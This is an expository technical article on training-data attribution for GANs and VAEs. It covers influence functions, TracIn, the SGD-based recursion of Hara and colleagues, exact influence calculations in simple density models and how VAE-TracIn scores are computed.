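# Training-data attribution for GANs and VAEs

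## GANs, VAEs and the question of which training images mattered

Training-data attribution is the study of how a machine-learning model depends on individual training examples. For an image model, the basic question is how the model would differ if a given training image had been absent. An answer can help to find corrupted images in a dataset, detect images that the model has memorized, or judge what deleting someone's photograph would change. Most attribution methods were developed for classifiers, which assign a label to each image. Attribution is harder for generative models, which learn the distribution of a set of images well enough to produce new ones, many without labels.

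Two such models are the generative adversarial network (GAN) and the variational autoencoder (VAE). Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) counted both among the three most popular approaches to deep generative modelling at the time. Attention has since largely moved to diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many small steps. GANs are still in use, partly because they take little computation to run. *Data Cleansing for GANs* (Terashita, Ohashi and Hara, 2025) describes them as computationally lighter than diffusion models and lists super-resolution, 3D reconstruction and audio synthesis among their applications.

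### How the two models learn

A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator $G$ turns a latent code $z$, a vector of random numbers from some simple distribution, into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image is real and did not come from the generator. Training pits the two against each other over a single quantity, which in its original form (leaving out a constant factor that Goodfellow includes) is

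$$\min_G \max_D \; V = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big].$$

The first term is an average over training images $x$ and is large when the discriminator scores real images near 1. The second is an average over latent codes and is large when the discriminator scores generated images near 0. Training updates the discriminator to increase $V$ and the generator to decrease it. Each step takes a small batch of real images and a batch of latent codes, computes a gradient for each network, and updates both networks at once. If both networks have enough capacity, then at equilibrium the generator's images follow the distribution of the training data and the discriminator outputs 1/2 for every image. Goodfellow warns that the convergence proof relies on convexity, which neural networks lack. He also notes that the generator's gradient vanishes when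 the discriminator confidently rejects its images, so in practice the generator is often trained to maximize $\log D(G(z))$ instead.

A VAE also has two networks, but they work on the same side. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced it as a way to fit a model in which each image $x$ arises from an unseen latent code $z$. The decoder gives $p(x|z)$, the distribution of images for a given code. To fit it by maximum likelihood one would want the total probability of each training image, but that means integrating over every possible code, and for a neural network the integral is out of reach. So Kingma and Welling add an encoder, $q(z|x)$, which maps an image to a distribution over the codes that could have produced it. With the encoder in hand they can compute a lower bound on the image's log-likelihood, the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

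$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathrm{ELBO}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term measures reconstruction, meaning how probable the original image is under the decoder, given a code drawn from the encoder's output for that image. With the usual Gaussian decoder, this reduces to squared pixel error. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It keeps the encoder's output close to a fixed prior $p(z)$, normally a standard Gaussian. The bound is lower than the true log-likelihood by exactly the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true distribution of codes given the image. Training minimizes the negative ELBO, averaged over the training images.

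Drawing a random code in the middle of the computation would normally block the gradient. Kingma and Welling avoid this by having the encoder output a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ and setting $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is drawn from a standard Gaussian. The randomness then comes from outside the networks, so gradients can flow back to the encoder through $\mu$ and $\sigma$. In their experiments, one draw per image was enough with batches of 100 images.

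For attribution, the most important difference between VAEs and GANs is whether a training image's loss term contains the parameters of the network that generates images. The VAE's loss is a sum with one term per training image, and each term contains the parameters of both encoder and decoder, so removing an image removes its contribution to the gradient for both networks. In the GAN objective, a training image $x_i$ appears only in $\log D(x_i)$, which contains no generator parameters, so its derivative with respect to the generator is zero. The image affects the generator only by changing the discriminator, which then scores generated images differently from the next step on.

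In *Influence Estimation for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Terashita, Ohashi and colleagues (2021) give this detour as one of two reasons why methods for classifiers do not carry over to GANs. The other is that a GAN's losses are poor measures of image quality, because a generator can have a low loss when its images are excellent or when its discriminator is weak.

### Influence as the effect of leaving one image out

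Write $\theta$ for a model's parameters after training on all $N$ images, and $\theta_{-i}$ for its parameters after training again without image $x_i$. Let $\ell(x';\theta)$ be the loss on some image $x'$. Kong and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Understanding Instance-based Interpretability of Variational Auto-Encoders*, define the influence of $x_i$ on $x'$ as

$$I(x_i, x') = \ell(x';\theta_{-i}) - \ell(x';\theta).$$

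Suppose a VAE's loss on an image $x'$ is 90, and retraining without the training image $x_i$ raises it to 94. The influence of $x_i$ on $x'$ is $+4$, and $x_i$ is a proponent of $x'$ because training on it lowered the loss. If the loss had fallen to 87, the influence would be $-3$ and $x_i$ would be an opponent. The image $x'$ can come from anywhere, including the training set. When $x'$ is $x_i$ itself, the influence is called self-influence, which is how much the model's loss on an image rises when that image is left out of training.

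The signs of influence values are easy to misread in this literature. Koh and Liang's influence function, discussed below, measures how the loss changes when an image gets *more* weight, so helpful images have negative values.

Leave-one-out retraining measures influence directly, but it takes a prohibitive amount of computation. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 50,000 training images, so measuring the influence of every image would take 50,000 further training runs. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, call the procedure demanding even for about 100 examples. Nearly all the technical work in the field tries to estimate $\theta_{-i}$, the parameters learned without image $i$, or some quantity that depends on them, without retraining.

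### What to attribute when there are no labels

With a classifier, it is fairly obvious which loss to use. If someone asks why the model read a digit as a 7, the label identifies both the output to explain and the loss to compute. In *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) describe a prostate-cancer model with two outputs, the risk of death with treatment and without. A doctor knows what each number means and can ask which past patients shaped either number or the difference between them. The coordinates of a latent code and the pixels a generator produces have no such predefined meanings, and no pixel is right or wrong by itself.

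*A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) breaks any attribution into the behaviour to explain, the training entities credited, and the measure that connects them. If the entities are single images and the measure is the effect of removing one, only the behaviour remains to be chosen. It must be expressed as one number computed from the model, a target function $f(\theta)$. The influence of removing image $i$ then has the general form $f(\theta_{-i}) - f(\theta)$. Work on GANs and VAEs offers four candidates for $f$.

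Kong and Chaudhuri ask which training images are most responsible for raising the likelihood of a particular image. A VAE cannot compute that likelihood, so they use its loss instead, which for the standard model is the negative ELBO. This approach suits any model that assigns every image a density or a bound on one. A GAN provides neither because, as Goodfellow explains, its training requires only the ability to draw samples. Its discriminator can score any image, but that score may provide little information about the generator.

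**The latent code of a given image.** The question is which training images led the encoder to place an image where it did in the latent space. Crabbé and van der Schaar point out that people often keep the encoder for a later task and discard the decoder. The training loss depends on both, so an influence computed from the whole loss also reflects the unused decoder. They instead specify a label-free loss and the set of parameters that matter, and differentiate only with respect to those parameters. This makes sense for a VAE but not for a standard GAN, which has no encoder.

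**The image generated from a given latent code.** With $z$ fixed, we can ask how the output of the generator or decoder would change if $x_i$ had been left out of training. This comes closest to what people usually mean when they ask where a generated picture came from, and it applies to both GANs and VAEs. But an image consists of thousands of numbers, so we have to choose how to summarize the change as a single number. Terashita and colleagues (2021) show how to estimate the change in the generator's loss at a given $z$. This is convenient to compute, but it doesn't isolate the change in the image, because the loss also depends on the discriminator, which changes too.

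Attribution can target the quality of a model's outputs as a whole. The target function is then the score of a large set of generated images on an evaluation metric such as the inception score, which rewards images that a classifier can recognize and that vary in what they show. A training image is harmful if removing it is expected to improve the score, and data cleansing means removing the harmful images and training again. Kong and Chaudhuri treat this as a separate line of research from their own. The separation makes sense because a training image can be a strong proponent of one generated image and still lower the score of the whole set.

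### Three ways to avoid retraining

If removing an image changes the parameters only slightly, the chain rule gives $f(\theta_{-i}) - f(\theta) \approx \nabla f(\theta)^\top(\theta_{-i} - \theta)$. The gradient of the target function $f$ is easy to compute, but the parameter shift $\theta_{-i} - \theta$ is hard to estimate, and the methods below differ mainly in how they estimate it.

The oldest of them comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it to deep learning. They start by giving image $x_i$ a slightly larger weight $\epsilon$ in the training loss and working out how the best parameters move in response. The answer is

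$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla \ell(x_i;\theta),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Removing the image amounts to setting $\epsilon = -1/N$, which leads to

$$I(x_i, x') \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla \ell(x';\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(x_i;\theta).$$

The Hessian accounts for how strongly the other images constrain the parameters. If $x_i$ moves the parameters in a direction that hardly affects the loss on the rest of the data, removing it shifts them a lot, so its influence is large. Comparing only raw pixels or gradients doesn't capture this effect.

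The derivation assumes that training has found the exact minimum of the loss, and that the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex. When these conditions hold, the estimates are very accurate. Koh and Liang took a logistic regression model trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and picked a test digit that the model got wrong. They then retrained the model without each of the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence in turn, and the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. Building and inverting $H$ for a model with $p$ parameters takes on the order of $Np^2 + p^3$ operations, but the formula only uses $H^{-1}$ times a vector. Koh and Liang approximated that product from Hessian-vector products, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient.

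Neural networks have non-convex losses and are not trained to exact convergence, so the Hessian may have no inverse. The usual fix is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix, but Deng and colleagues cite work showing that the accuracy of the result is sensitive to the size of that addition. Kong and Chaudhuri implemented Koh and Liang's method for VAEs and found it inaccurate, possibly because the Hessian-vector products were unstable. The problem is worse for GANs, because their training seeks the equilibrium of a game and there is no single loss at whose minimum one could take a Hessian.

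TracIn drops second derivatives altogether. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, begin from an idealized case in which training uses one example at a time. Each step changes the loss on $x'$ by some amount, and they credit that change to the example used in the step. Summed over all examples, these credits equal the total fall in the loss on $x'$ from the start of training to the end. For small steps the credit is roughly the learning rate $\eta$ times the dot product of two gradients. Recomputing it at every step would mean replaying the whole of training, so the practical version uses $C$ saved checkpoints $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_C$:

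$$\mathrm{TracIn}(x_i, x') = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \eta_c\, \nabla \ell(x_i;\theta_c)^\top \nabla \ell(x';\theta_c).$$

For example, a model might have two parameters and a learning rate of 0.1, with a gradient at some checkpoint of $(1, 2)$ for the training image and $(3, -1)$ for the other image. The term is $0.1 \times (1\times 3 + 2 \times (-1)) = 0.1$, so a step on the training image lowers the loss on the other image by about 0.1, and the training image counts as a proponent at this checkpoint. If the second gradient were $(3, -2)$, the term would be $-0.1$. Kong and Chaudhuri's version for VAEs, VAE-TracIn, leaves out the learning rate and also averages over the encoder's random codes. Garima and colleagues had found that weighting the checkpoints equally gave similar results.

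TracIn assumes plain gradient descent in small steps, and between checkpoints it assumes a constant learning rate and one visit to each example. Garima and colleagues tested the small-step assumption on an MNIST classifier with 240,000 parameters and found a correlation of 0.978 between the first-order estimate and the true change in loss at each step. The choice of checkpoints matters more. Gradients late in training are small and carry little information, and a single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step calculation than the final checkpoint did. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes the reliance on selected checkpoints as the method's weak point.

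The best-known evidence for TracIn is a test with mislabelled images. Garima and colleagues gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images an incorrect label and ranked all the images by self-influence. The first fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than 50% for the Hessian-based method and for one other method. This is a good result for classifiers, but the test cannot be repeated unchanged on a model without labels. It also shows only that the scores can identify odd images, not that they predict what retraining would do.

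TracIn keeps the training set fixed and divides up what happened during training among the examples. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) classes it apart from the other estimators for this reason, since they are based on a hypothetical change to the training set. Garima and colleagues consider TracIn's approach an advantage. If a dataset contains two copies of an image, deleting one probably changes nothing, so leave-one-out influence will be close to zero for both, although the pair together may matter a great deal. TracIn gives each copy a share of the influence. Which behaviour is preferable depends on the question, but a TracIn score is not meant to predict the effect of removing an image and retraining.

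Hara and colleagues keep removal as the definition and follow its effect through training step by step. They imagine a second run with the same starting parameters and the same sequence of batches, except that $x_i$ is missing from every batch that contained it. Let $\Delta_t$ be the difference between the parameters of the two runs at step $t$. It is zero until the first batch $S_t$ with $x_i$ in it, where the missing gradient opens a gap of $\frac{\eta_t}{|S_t|}\nabla\ell(x_i;\theta_t)$. Every later step without the image then transforms the gap:

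$$\Delta_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta_t H_t)\,\Delta_t,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch. Whenever the image would have come round again, a new gap adds to the old one.

Suppose the recursion has a single parameter, the learning rate is 0.1 and the initial gap is 0.05. If the curvature is 2, each step multiplies the gap by 0.8, and after ten steps it is about 0.005, so the image's effect has nearly vanished. If the curvature is $-2$, as it can be for a non-convex loss, each step multiplies the gap by 1.2, and after ten steps it is about 0.31. The estimate's error can also grow this way. Hara and colleagues prove a uniform bound on the error for smooth, strongly convex losses, but for non-convex losses their bound grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps.

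The method requires a twice-differentiable loss, but the loss need not be convex and the model need not have converged. It can score every training image in a single backward pass through the stored steps, starting from the gradient of the target function, but this requires storing the parameters from every step of training. If every factor $(I - \eta_t H_t)$ is replaced by the identity, so that gaps persist unchanged, the score becomes a sum of dot products much like TracIn's, except that the gradient for $x'$ is taken at the end of training instead of during it.

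That simplification would not work for a GAN. A training image affects the generator only through the way the generator's gradient depends on the discriminator's parameters, and that dependence is a second derivative. Terashita and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that simple extensions of Hessian-free methods therefore cannot handle GANs. They instead extend the estimators of Koh and Liang and of Hara and colleagues, replacing the Hessian with a joint Jacobian that covers both networks. A VAE's training images act on all its parameters directly, so first-order methods, which need less computation, can be used for VAEs.

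### Where the field stands in 2025 and 2026

Deng and colleagues sort current methods into four main families. The first is influence functions, which descend from the work of Koh and Liang. The second is training-dynamics methods, which include TracIn and the recursion of Hara and colleagues. The third averages the effect of adding an example to many subsets of the data, and the fourth trains a simpler model to predict how the original would respond to changes in its training set. Their table of common target functions for generative models has entries for large language models, diffusion models and the image-text model CLIP, but not for GANs or VAEs.

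The surveys in more recent papers point the same way. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) describes attribution's expansion into diffusion and text-to-image systems, and *Motion Attribution for Video Generation* (2026) traces its development from classifiers to diffusion models and extends it to video. Diffusion models add a complication because their gradients depend on the noise level at which they are computed, which can bias the scores. Recent work also considers commercial and legal uses. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) cautions that attribution scores alone establish neither copying nor a right to payment, which applies equally to the older and smaller models.

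## Influence computed exactly in simple density models

For a few classical density models, one can work out exactly what removing a training point does, with no checkpoints, gradients or Hessians. Kong and Chaudhuri analysed three of them before turning to VAEs, to find out what influence should look like. Each model assigns a probability density $p(x')$ to any point $x'$, so the natural loss is $-\log p(x')$, and the influence of a training point $x_i$ becomes

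$$I(x_i, x') = \log p(x') - \log p_{-i}(x'),$$

where $p_{-i}$ is the density after refitting without $x_i$. Proponents of $x'$ thus raise the density there, and opponents lower it. $N$ is again the number of training points, and $d$ is the number of dimensions, which for an image is the number of pixel values.

### Nearest neighbours and kernels

The $k$-nearest-neighbour estimator needs only the distance $R_k$ from $x'$ to its $k$-th nearest training point. A ball of that radius holds a fraction $k/N$ of the data, so the estimated density is that fraction divided by the ball's volume:

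$$p(x') = \frac{k}{N\,V_d\,R_k^d},$$

where $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. Removing any training point changes $N$ to $N-1$. If the point was one of the $k$ nearest, the ball must also grow until it reaches the next neighbour, at distance $R_{k+1}$. The influence is therefore

$$I(x_i, x') = \log\frac{N-1}{N} + d\,\log\frac{R_{k+1}}{R_k}$$

for the $k$ nearest points, and only the first term for all the others. With 1,000 points in two dimensions and an $R_{k+1}$ that is 5% larger than $R_k$, each of the $k$ neighbours has an influence of about $+0.097$ and every other point has $-0.001$. These opponents do very little harm. They lower the density at $x'$ only because they take up a share of the total probability, which has to add up to one.

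For self-influence, a training point counts as its own nearest neighbour. Its score is high when $R_{k+1}$ is much larger than $R_k$, which happens in a cluster of exactly $k$ points far from everything else. Removing one of them means the ball must extend to another cluster. A single stray point can score low for any $k$ above 1, because its $k$-th and next neighbours are both far away and at nearly the same distance. High self-influence in this model therefore depends on the choice of $k$ and is an unreliable sign of an outlier.

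The kernel density estimator places a small Gaussian bump on every training point and averages them. The width of the bumps is called the bandwidth. Let $K(x'-x_i)$ be the height at $x'$ of the bump centred on $x_i$, and let $w_i$ be that bump's share of the total:

$$w_i = \frac{K(x'-x_i)}{\sum_j K(x'-x_j)}, \qquad I(x_i,x') = \log\frac{N-1}{N} - \log(1-w_i).$$

A training point is a proponent of $x'$ exactly when its share is above $1/N$. The bumps fall off with distance, so the nearest points are the strongest proponents and the farthest are the strongest opponents. Even a very distant point cannot have an influence below $\log\frac{N-1}{N}$, or about $-1/N$. Kong and Chaudhuri mistakenly write in one sentence that a larger distance gives a higher influence, but their formula and their next sentence both imply the opposite.

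A point's own bump peaks at the point itself, so its self-influence depends on how much the other bumps add there. If ten training points coincide and the rest are far away, each has a share of 0.1 and, with $N = 1000$, a self-influence of about 0.10. If the nearest other point is six bandwidths away and the rest are much farther, the self-influence is 18, and removing the point divides the density at that spot by about 65 million. Van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, note more generally that a kernel estimate in a sparse region can depend on very few observations. For example, Kim and Scott (2011), in *Robust Kernel Density Estimation*, added 20 stray points to 200 points from a mixture of Gaussians, and the estimate changed markedly where the density was low. Their remedy is to give outlying points less weight.

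A point with high self-influence is not necessarily valuable to the model as a whole. *Efficient Computation and Analysis of Distributional Shapley Values* (Kwon, Rivas and Zou, 2020) derives a formula for how much a point improves a kernel density estimate on average, over random training sets of different sizes. Improvement is measured by the estimate's squared error, integrated over the whole space. When the bandwidth is small, the part of the value that differs between points is roughly proportional to the true density around the point. The most valuable points are then those in crowded regions, which have the lowest self-influence. The choice of target function can therefore reverse the ranking of points, even in this simple model.

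The share $w_i$ also appears in work on diffusion models. Adding Gaussian noise to a set of training images turns their distribution into a kernel density estimate, and a diffusion model learns the score of that density, which is the gradient of its logarithm. *Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models* (Scarvelis and Solomon, 2025) calculates how the ideal score at a noisy image changes when one training image gains a little weight. The change is the difference between the score from that image alone and the score from the whole dataset, multiplied by the ratio of the two densities, which is $N w_i$ for $N$ training images. A trained network only approximates the ideal score, but the paper's estimates correlated with how generated images changed after retraining.

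### A Gaussian cluster

In both models above, a training point affects the density only near itself, apart from the small $-1/N$ effect. A Gaussian fits a single mean and variance to all its points, so each point affects the density everywhere.

This example uses the training data $-2, -1, 0, 1, 2$ and measures each point's influence on the density at $x' = 0$. Maximum likelihood sets the mean to the average of the data and the variance to the average squared distance from that mean. Refitting without each point in turn gives the following values. By symmetry, removing $-1$ or $-2$ has the same effect as removing $1$ or $2$, respectively.

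| Point removed | Mean | Variance | Loss at 0 | Influence on 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 2 | 1.2655 | |
| 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.3771 | +0.112 |
| 1 | −0.25 | 2.1875 | 1.3246 | +0.059 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1.25 | 1.1305 | −0.135 |

The point 0 is a proponent of itself, as expected. The point 2 is an opponent, although it belongs to the same small cluster. Removing it moves the mean away from 0, which adds 0.100 to the loss, but also makes the curve narrower and taller, which subtracts 0.235.

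For the general case, Kong and Chaudhuri consider several clusters so far apart that each can have its own Gaussian, with the same variance in every direction. Suppose $x'$ lies in a cluster of $N_0$ points with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$ per dimension. The loss is

$$\ell(x') = -\log\frac{N_0}{N} + \frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi s^2) + \frac{|x'-m|^2}{2s^2}.$$

The positions of the two points relative to the mean are $u = x'-m$ and $v = x_i - m$. Removing $x_i$ from the cluster changes three things, and for large $N_0$, terms of order $1/N_0$ and $1/N$ are enough.

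The cluster's weight falls from $N_0/N$ to $(N_0-1)/(N-1)$, which adds about $1/N_0 - 1/N$ to the loss. The mean moves away from $x_i$ by about $v/N_0$, which adds $u\cdot v/(N_0 s^2)$. The variance changes by about $(s^2 - |v|^2/d)/N_0$, so it shrinks if $x_i$ was farther out than average and grows if $x_i$ was closer in. Multiplying that change by the derivative of the loss with respect to $s^2$ gives the last term in the sum:

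$$I(x_i,x') \approx \frac{1}{N_0}-\frac{1}{N} + \frac{u\cdot v}{N_0 s^2} + \frac{d}{2N_0}\Big(1-\frac{|u|^2}{d s^2}\Big)\Big(1-\frac{|v|^2}{d s^2}\Big).$$

Since $2\,u\cdot v = |u|^2+|v|^2-|x'-x_i|^2$, the same result can be written in terms of distances:

$$I(x_i,x') \approx \frac{d+2}{2N_0} - \frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{2N_0 s^2}\left[\frac{|x'-m|^2\,|x_i-m|^2}{d\,s^2} - |x'-x_i|^2\right].$$

This formula corrects an error in the one published by Kong and Chaudhuri, where the first term in the brackets is $|x'-m|^2/s^2$, without the factor $|x_i-m|^2/d$. For example, consider a single cluster of 1,000 points in one dimension with mean 0 and variance 1, where $x_i$ and $x'$ are both a training point at 3. Refitting without that point raises its loss by 0.041. The corrected formula also gives 0.041, but the published one gives 0.005.

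The published formula also has inconsistent units, because it subtracts a squared distance from a ratio that has no units. As a result, it depends on the scale of the data, unlike the corrected expression. Influence cannot depend on scale, because multiplying every pixel value by 255 shifts all log-densities by the same constant, which cancels when one is subtracted from another.

### Why half of a cluster can be opponents

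When $x_i$ belongs to a different cluster from $x'$, removing it only increases the weight of the cluster that contains $x'$, and the influence is about $-1/N$. Strong opponents can therefore come only from the same cluster as $x'$. Kong and Chaudhuri call this surprising. Their conclusion still holds after the correction, but the condition they attach to it does not.

In high dimensions, nearly all points drawn from a Gaussian lie at about the same distance from its mean, with $|v|^2$ close to $d s^2$. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) proves a tail bound which implies that, for $d = 784$ (the number of pixels in an MNIST image), $|v|^2$ differs from $d s^2$ by more than 25% for fewer than 0.5% of points. Both brackets in the variance term are then close to zero, and the term is typically of size $1/N_0$. The weight term is never larger than that.

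The mean term is much larger. The dot product $u \cdot v$ is a sum of $d$ products, each as likely to be negative as positive, so its typical size is $\sqrt{d}\,s^2$ and the mean term contributes about $\pm\sqrt{d}/N_0$. In 784 dimensions that is $\pm 28/N_0$. The sign of the influence therefore depends almost entirely on the sign of $u \cdot v$, which is positive when $x_i$ and $x'$ lie on the same side of the mean. For a typical $x'$, about half of the cluster lies on the other side. Those points are opponents, because removing one of them moves the mean towards $x'$ and raises the density there.

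This is consistent with random vectors in high dimensions being almost orthogonal, because orthogonality is judged by the normalized dot product, which is divided by the lengths of both vectors, and those lengths are very large. *Lecture notes on high-dimensional data* (2021) states that in 100,000 or more dimensions, two random Gaussian points have a normalized dot product of at most 0.1 with a probability of at least 0.9. In 784 dimensions the normalized product is typically only about 0.04, yet the mean term is still about 28 times the size of the others.

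Kong and Chaudhuri expect strong opponents when $|x'-x_i|^2$ exceeds roughly $(1+s^2)d + 2s^2$. Under the corrected formula, the threshold for typical points is about $2ds^2$, which is also the typical squared distance between two members of the cluster. The two thresholds nearly agree when $s = 1$. With $s = 0.3$, a plausible value for pixels scaled between 0 and 1, their threshold is about $1.09d$ while typical squared distances are only $0.18d$, so almost no point would qualify. Real images don't follow a single round Gaussian, but same-class opponents are also common in the VAEs that Kong and Chaudhuri trained on MNIST.

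A point's strongest proponents are the training points nearest to it in the nearest-neighbour and kernel estimators. Kong and Chaudhuri also conclude this for the Gaussian mixture model, but in a Gaussian cluster a point farther from the mean in the same direction moves the mean and variance more. A training point therefore need not be its own strongest proponent, even when the calculation is exact. In the one-dimensional example with 1,000 points, a training point at 4 has an influence of 0.072 on the point at 3, compared with the 0.041 that the point at 3 has on itself. Refitting gives 0.073 for the point at 4.

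### Self-influence in a Gaussian cluster

Setting $x' = x_i$ in the corrected formula gives the self-influence:

$$I(x_i,x_i) \approx \frac{d+2}{2N_0} - \frac{1}{N} + \frac{|x_i-m|^4}{2N_0\,d\,s^4}.$$

Self-influence grows with the fourth power of the distance from the mean, measured in units of $s$. The published formula uses the square of the distance instead. Both rank the points within a cluster in the same order, with the outermost highest, but the published formula greatly understates how much more self-influence outliers have. Van den Burg and Williams remark that removing an observation barely changes a fitted Gaussian unless the observation is an outlier, and the fourth power shows how large the change can then be. In a one-dimensional cluster of 1,000 points, a point one standard deviation from the mean has a self-influence of 0.001. At ten standard deviations, the fourth-power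 formula gives 5.0. Refitting gives 5.6, because removing such an extreme point is no longer a small change.

The correction also changes how clusters compare. For a typical point in high dimensions, $|x_i-m|^2$ is about $d s^2$, so the variance cancels and the self-influence is roughly $d/N_0$. In 784 dimensions, that is about 7.8 for a cluster of 100 points and 0.78 for a cluster of 1,000, regardless of variance. Kong and Chaudhuri say that high self-influence tends to occur in clusters with few points or a small variance, but only the part about few points is right.

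## Estimating influence in a VAE from stored gradients

A VAE has no simple formula for the effect of removing an image, because its density depends on the decoder, a neural network that has to learn its parameters by gradient descent. The definition of influence still applies. Kong and Chaudhuri work with a slightly more general loss than the negative ELBO, with a weight $\beta$ on the KL term:

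$$\ell(x;\theta) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big].$$

Setting $\beta = 1$ gives the standard VAE. The parameters $\theta$ consist of the decoder's parameters $\phi$ and the encoder's parameters $\psi$. If $q_{-i}$ and $p_{-i}$ are the encoder and decoder after retraining without $x_i$, then the influence of $x_i$ on $x'$ is

$$\begin{aligned} I(x_i,x') ={}& \beta\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q_{-i}(z|x')\,\|\,p(z)\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x')\,\|\,p(z)\big)\Big] \\ &+ \Big[\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x')}\log p(x'|z) - \mathbb{E}_{q_{-i}(z|x')}\log p_{-i}(x'|z)\Big]. \end{aligned}$$

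The first bracket is the change in the KL term, and the second is the change in reconstruction loss. In the earlier example, the loss on $x'$ rose from 90 to 94, with $\beta = 1$. The KL term might have fallen from 20 to 19 while the reconstruction loss rose from 70 to 75, giving an influence of $-1 + 5 = +4$. In that case, training on $x_i$ helped the model reconstruct $x'$ but moved the encoder's output for $x'$ farther from the prior.

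With $\beta = 1$, the loss on $x'$ equals $-\log p(x')$ plus the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true distribution of codes given $x'$, so this influence can differ from the change in log-likelihood. If that divergence grew from 6 to 9 in the example, a less accurate encoder accounts for 3 of the 4 units of increase in the loss, and the log-likelihood of $x'$ fell by only 1. An image can therefore be a strong proponent mainly because it improved the encoder, with little effect on what the decoder generates.

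### Averaging over random codes

The formula is hard to evaluate because it averages over all the codes that the encoder might produce for $x'$, and because it requires either a second model trained without $x_i$ or a compute-intensive Hessian-based estimate of that model.

With a Gaussian encoder and a standard Gaussian prior, the KL term is exactly $\frac12\sum_k(\mu_k^2+\sigma_k^2-1-\log\sigma_k^2)$, where $k$ runs over the coordinates of the code. The reconstruction term has no such expression because the decoder is nonlinear, so Kong and Chaudhuri average over $m$ random codes. They prove that, under mild conditions, $m$ of order $1/(e^2\delta)$ is enough for the averaged influence to fall within $e$ of the exact value with probability at least $1-\delta$.

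Chebyshev's inequality gives the same rate. If the estimate from a single draw has variance $v$, the average of $m$ independent draws has variance $v/m$, and the chance of an error larger than $e$ is at most $v/(me^2)$. Setting this bound equal to $\delta$ gives $m = v/(e^2\delta)$. For $v = 1$, $e = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, 80 codes are enough. Halving $e$ raises the number to 320, and halving $\delta$ raises it to 160.

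Small influences take many more codes to estimate. In the Gaussian cluster of the previous section, a typical influence in 784 dimensions was about $28/N_0$, or 0.005 for a cluster of 6,000 images, which is roughly the number of examples of each digit in MNIST. If influence in a VAE were equally small, a useful estimate would need an error of perhaps 0.001, and by the calculation above that would take 20 million codes with $v = 1$. Using the same random draws for both models would greatly reduce this number, because most of the noise cancels in the difference as long as the models are similar.

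The theorem bounds the error from sampling codes when comparing two trained models, one trained with $x_i$ and one without it. It does not bound the error from replacing the retrained model with gradients from the original training run, the approximation that makes VAE-TracIn computationally practical.

### How VAE-TracIn computes a score

VAE-TracIn applies TracIn's sum of gradient dot products to the VAE loss. At each saved checkpoint, the calculation for a training image $x_i$ and another image $x'$ goes as follows:

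1. Pass $x_i$ through the encoder to get $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and draw $m$ codes $z_k = \mu + \sigma\epsilon_k$.
2. For each code, compute the gradient of $-\log p(x_i|z_k)$ with respect to the decoder's parameters. The KL term contains none of these parameters, so the average of the $m$ gradients is the decoder gradient $g_\phi(x_i)$.
3. Compute the encoder gradient $g_\psi(x_i)$. One part is the gradient of the weighted KL term. The other is the average, over the sampled codes, of the gradient of the reconstruction loss, which reaches the encoder through $\mu$ and $\sigma$.
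4. Compute both gradients for $x'$ in the same way, take the dot product of the two decoder gradients and of the two encoder gradients, and add the results.

Summing over the $C$ checkpoints gives the score:

$$\text{VAE-TracIn}(x_i,x') = \sum_{c=1}^{C}\Big[g_\phi^{(c)}(x_i)^\top g_\phi^{(c)}(x') + g_\psi^{(c)}(x_i)^\top g_\psi^{(c)}(x')\Big].$$

For example, suppose the decoder has two parameters, the encoder has one, and $m = 2$. The two codes for $x_i$ give decoder gradients of $(1,3)$ and $(3,1)$, which average to $(2,2)$. If the averaged decoder gradient for $x'$ is $(1,-0.5)$, the decoder contributes a dot product of $2 - 1 = 1$. Encoder gradients of $0.5$ and $-0.4$ contribute $-0.2$, so this checkpoint adds $0.8$ to the score. Because the formula leaves out the learning rate, the total is useful for ranking images but not in the units of the loss.

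The score separates into a decoder part and an encoder part. This division differs from the one in the influence formula because the encoder gradient combines the KL and reconstruction terms. Separating those terms would require differentiating each one on its own.

With a Gaussian decoder of fixed variance, the decoder gradient is proportional to the reconstruction error, $\hat{x} - x$, backpropagated through the decoder. An image that the model reconstructs perfectly therefore has a decoder gradient of zero, even if it contributed a lot earlier in training. This is one reason to use checkpoints from the whole run and not just the end.

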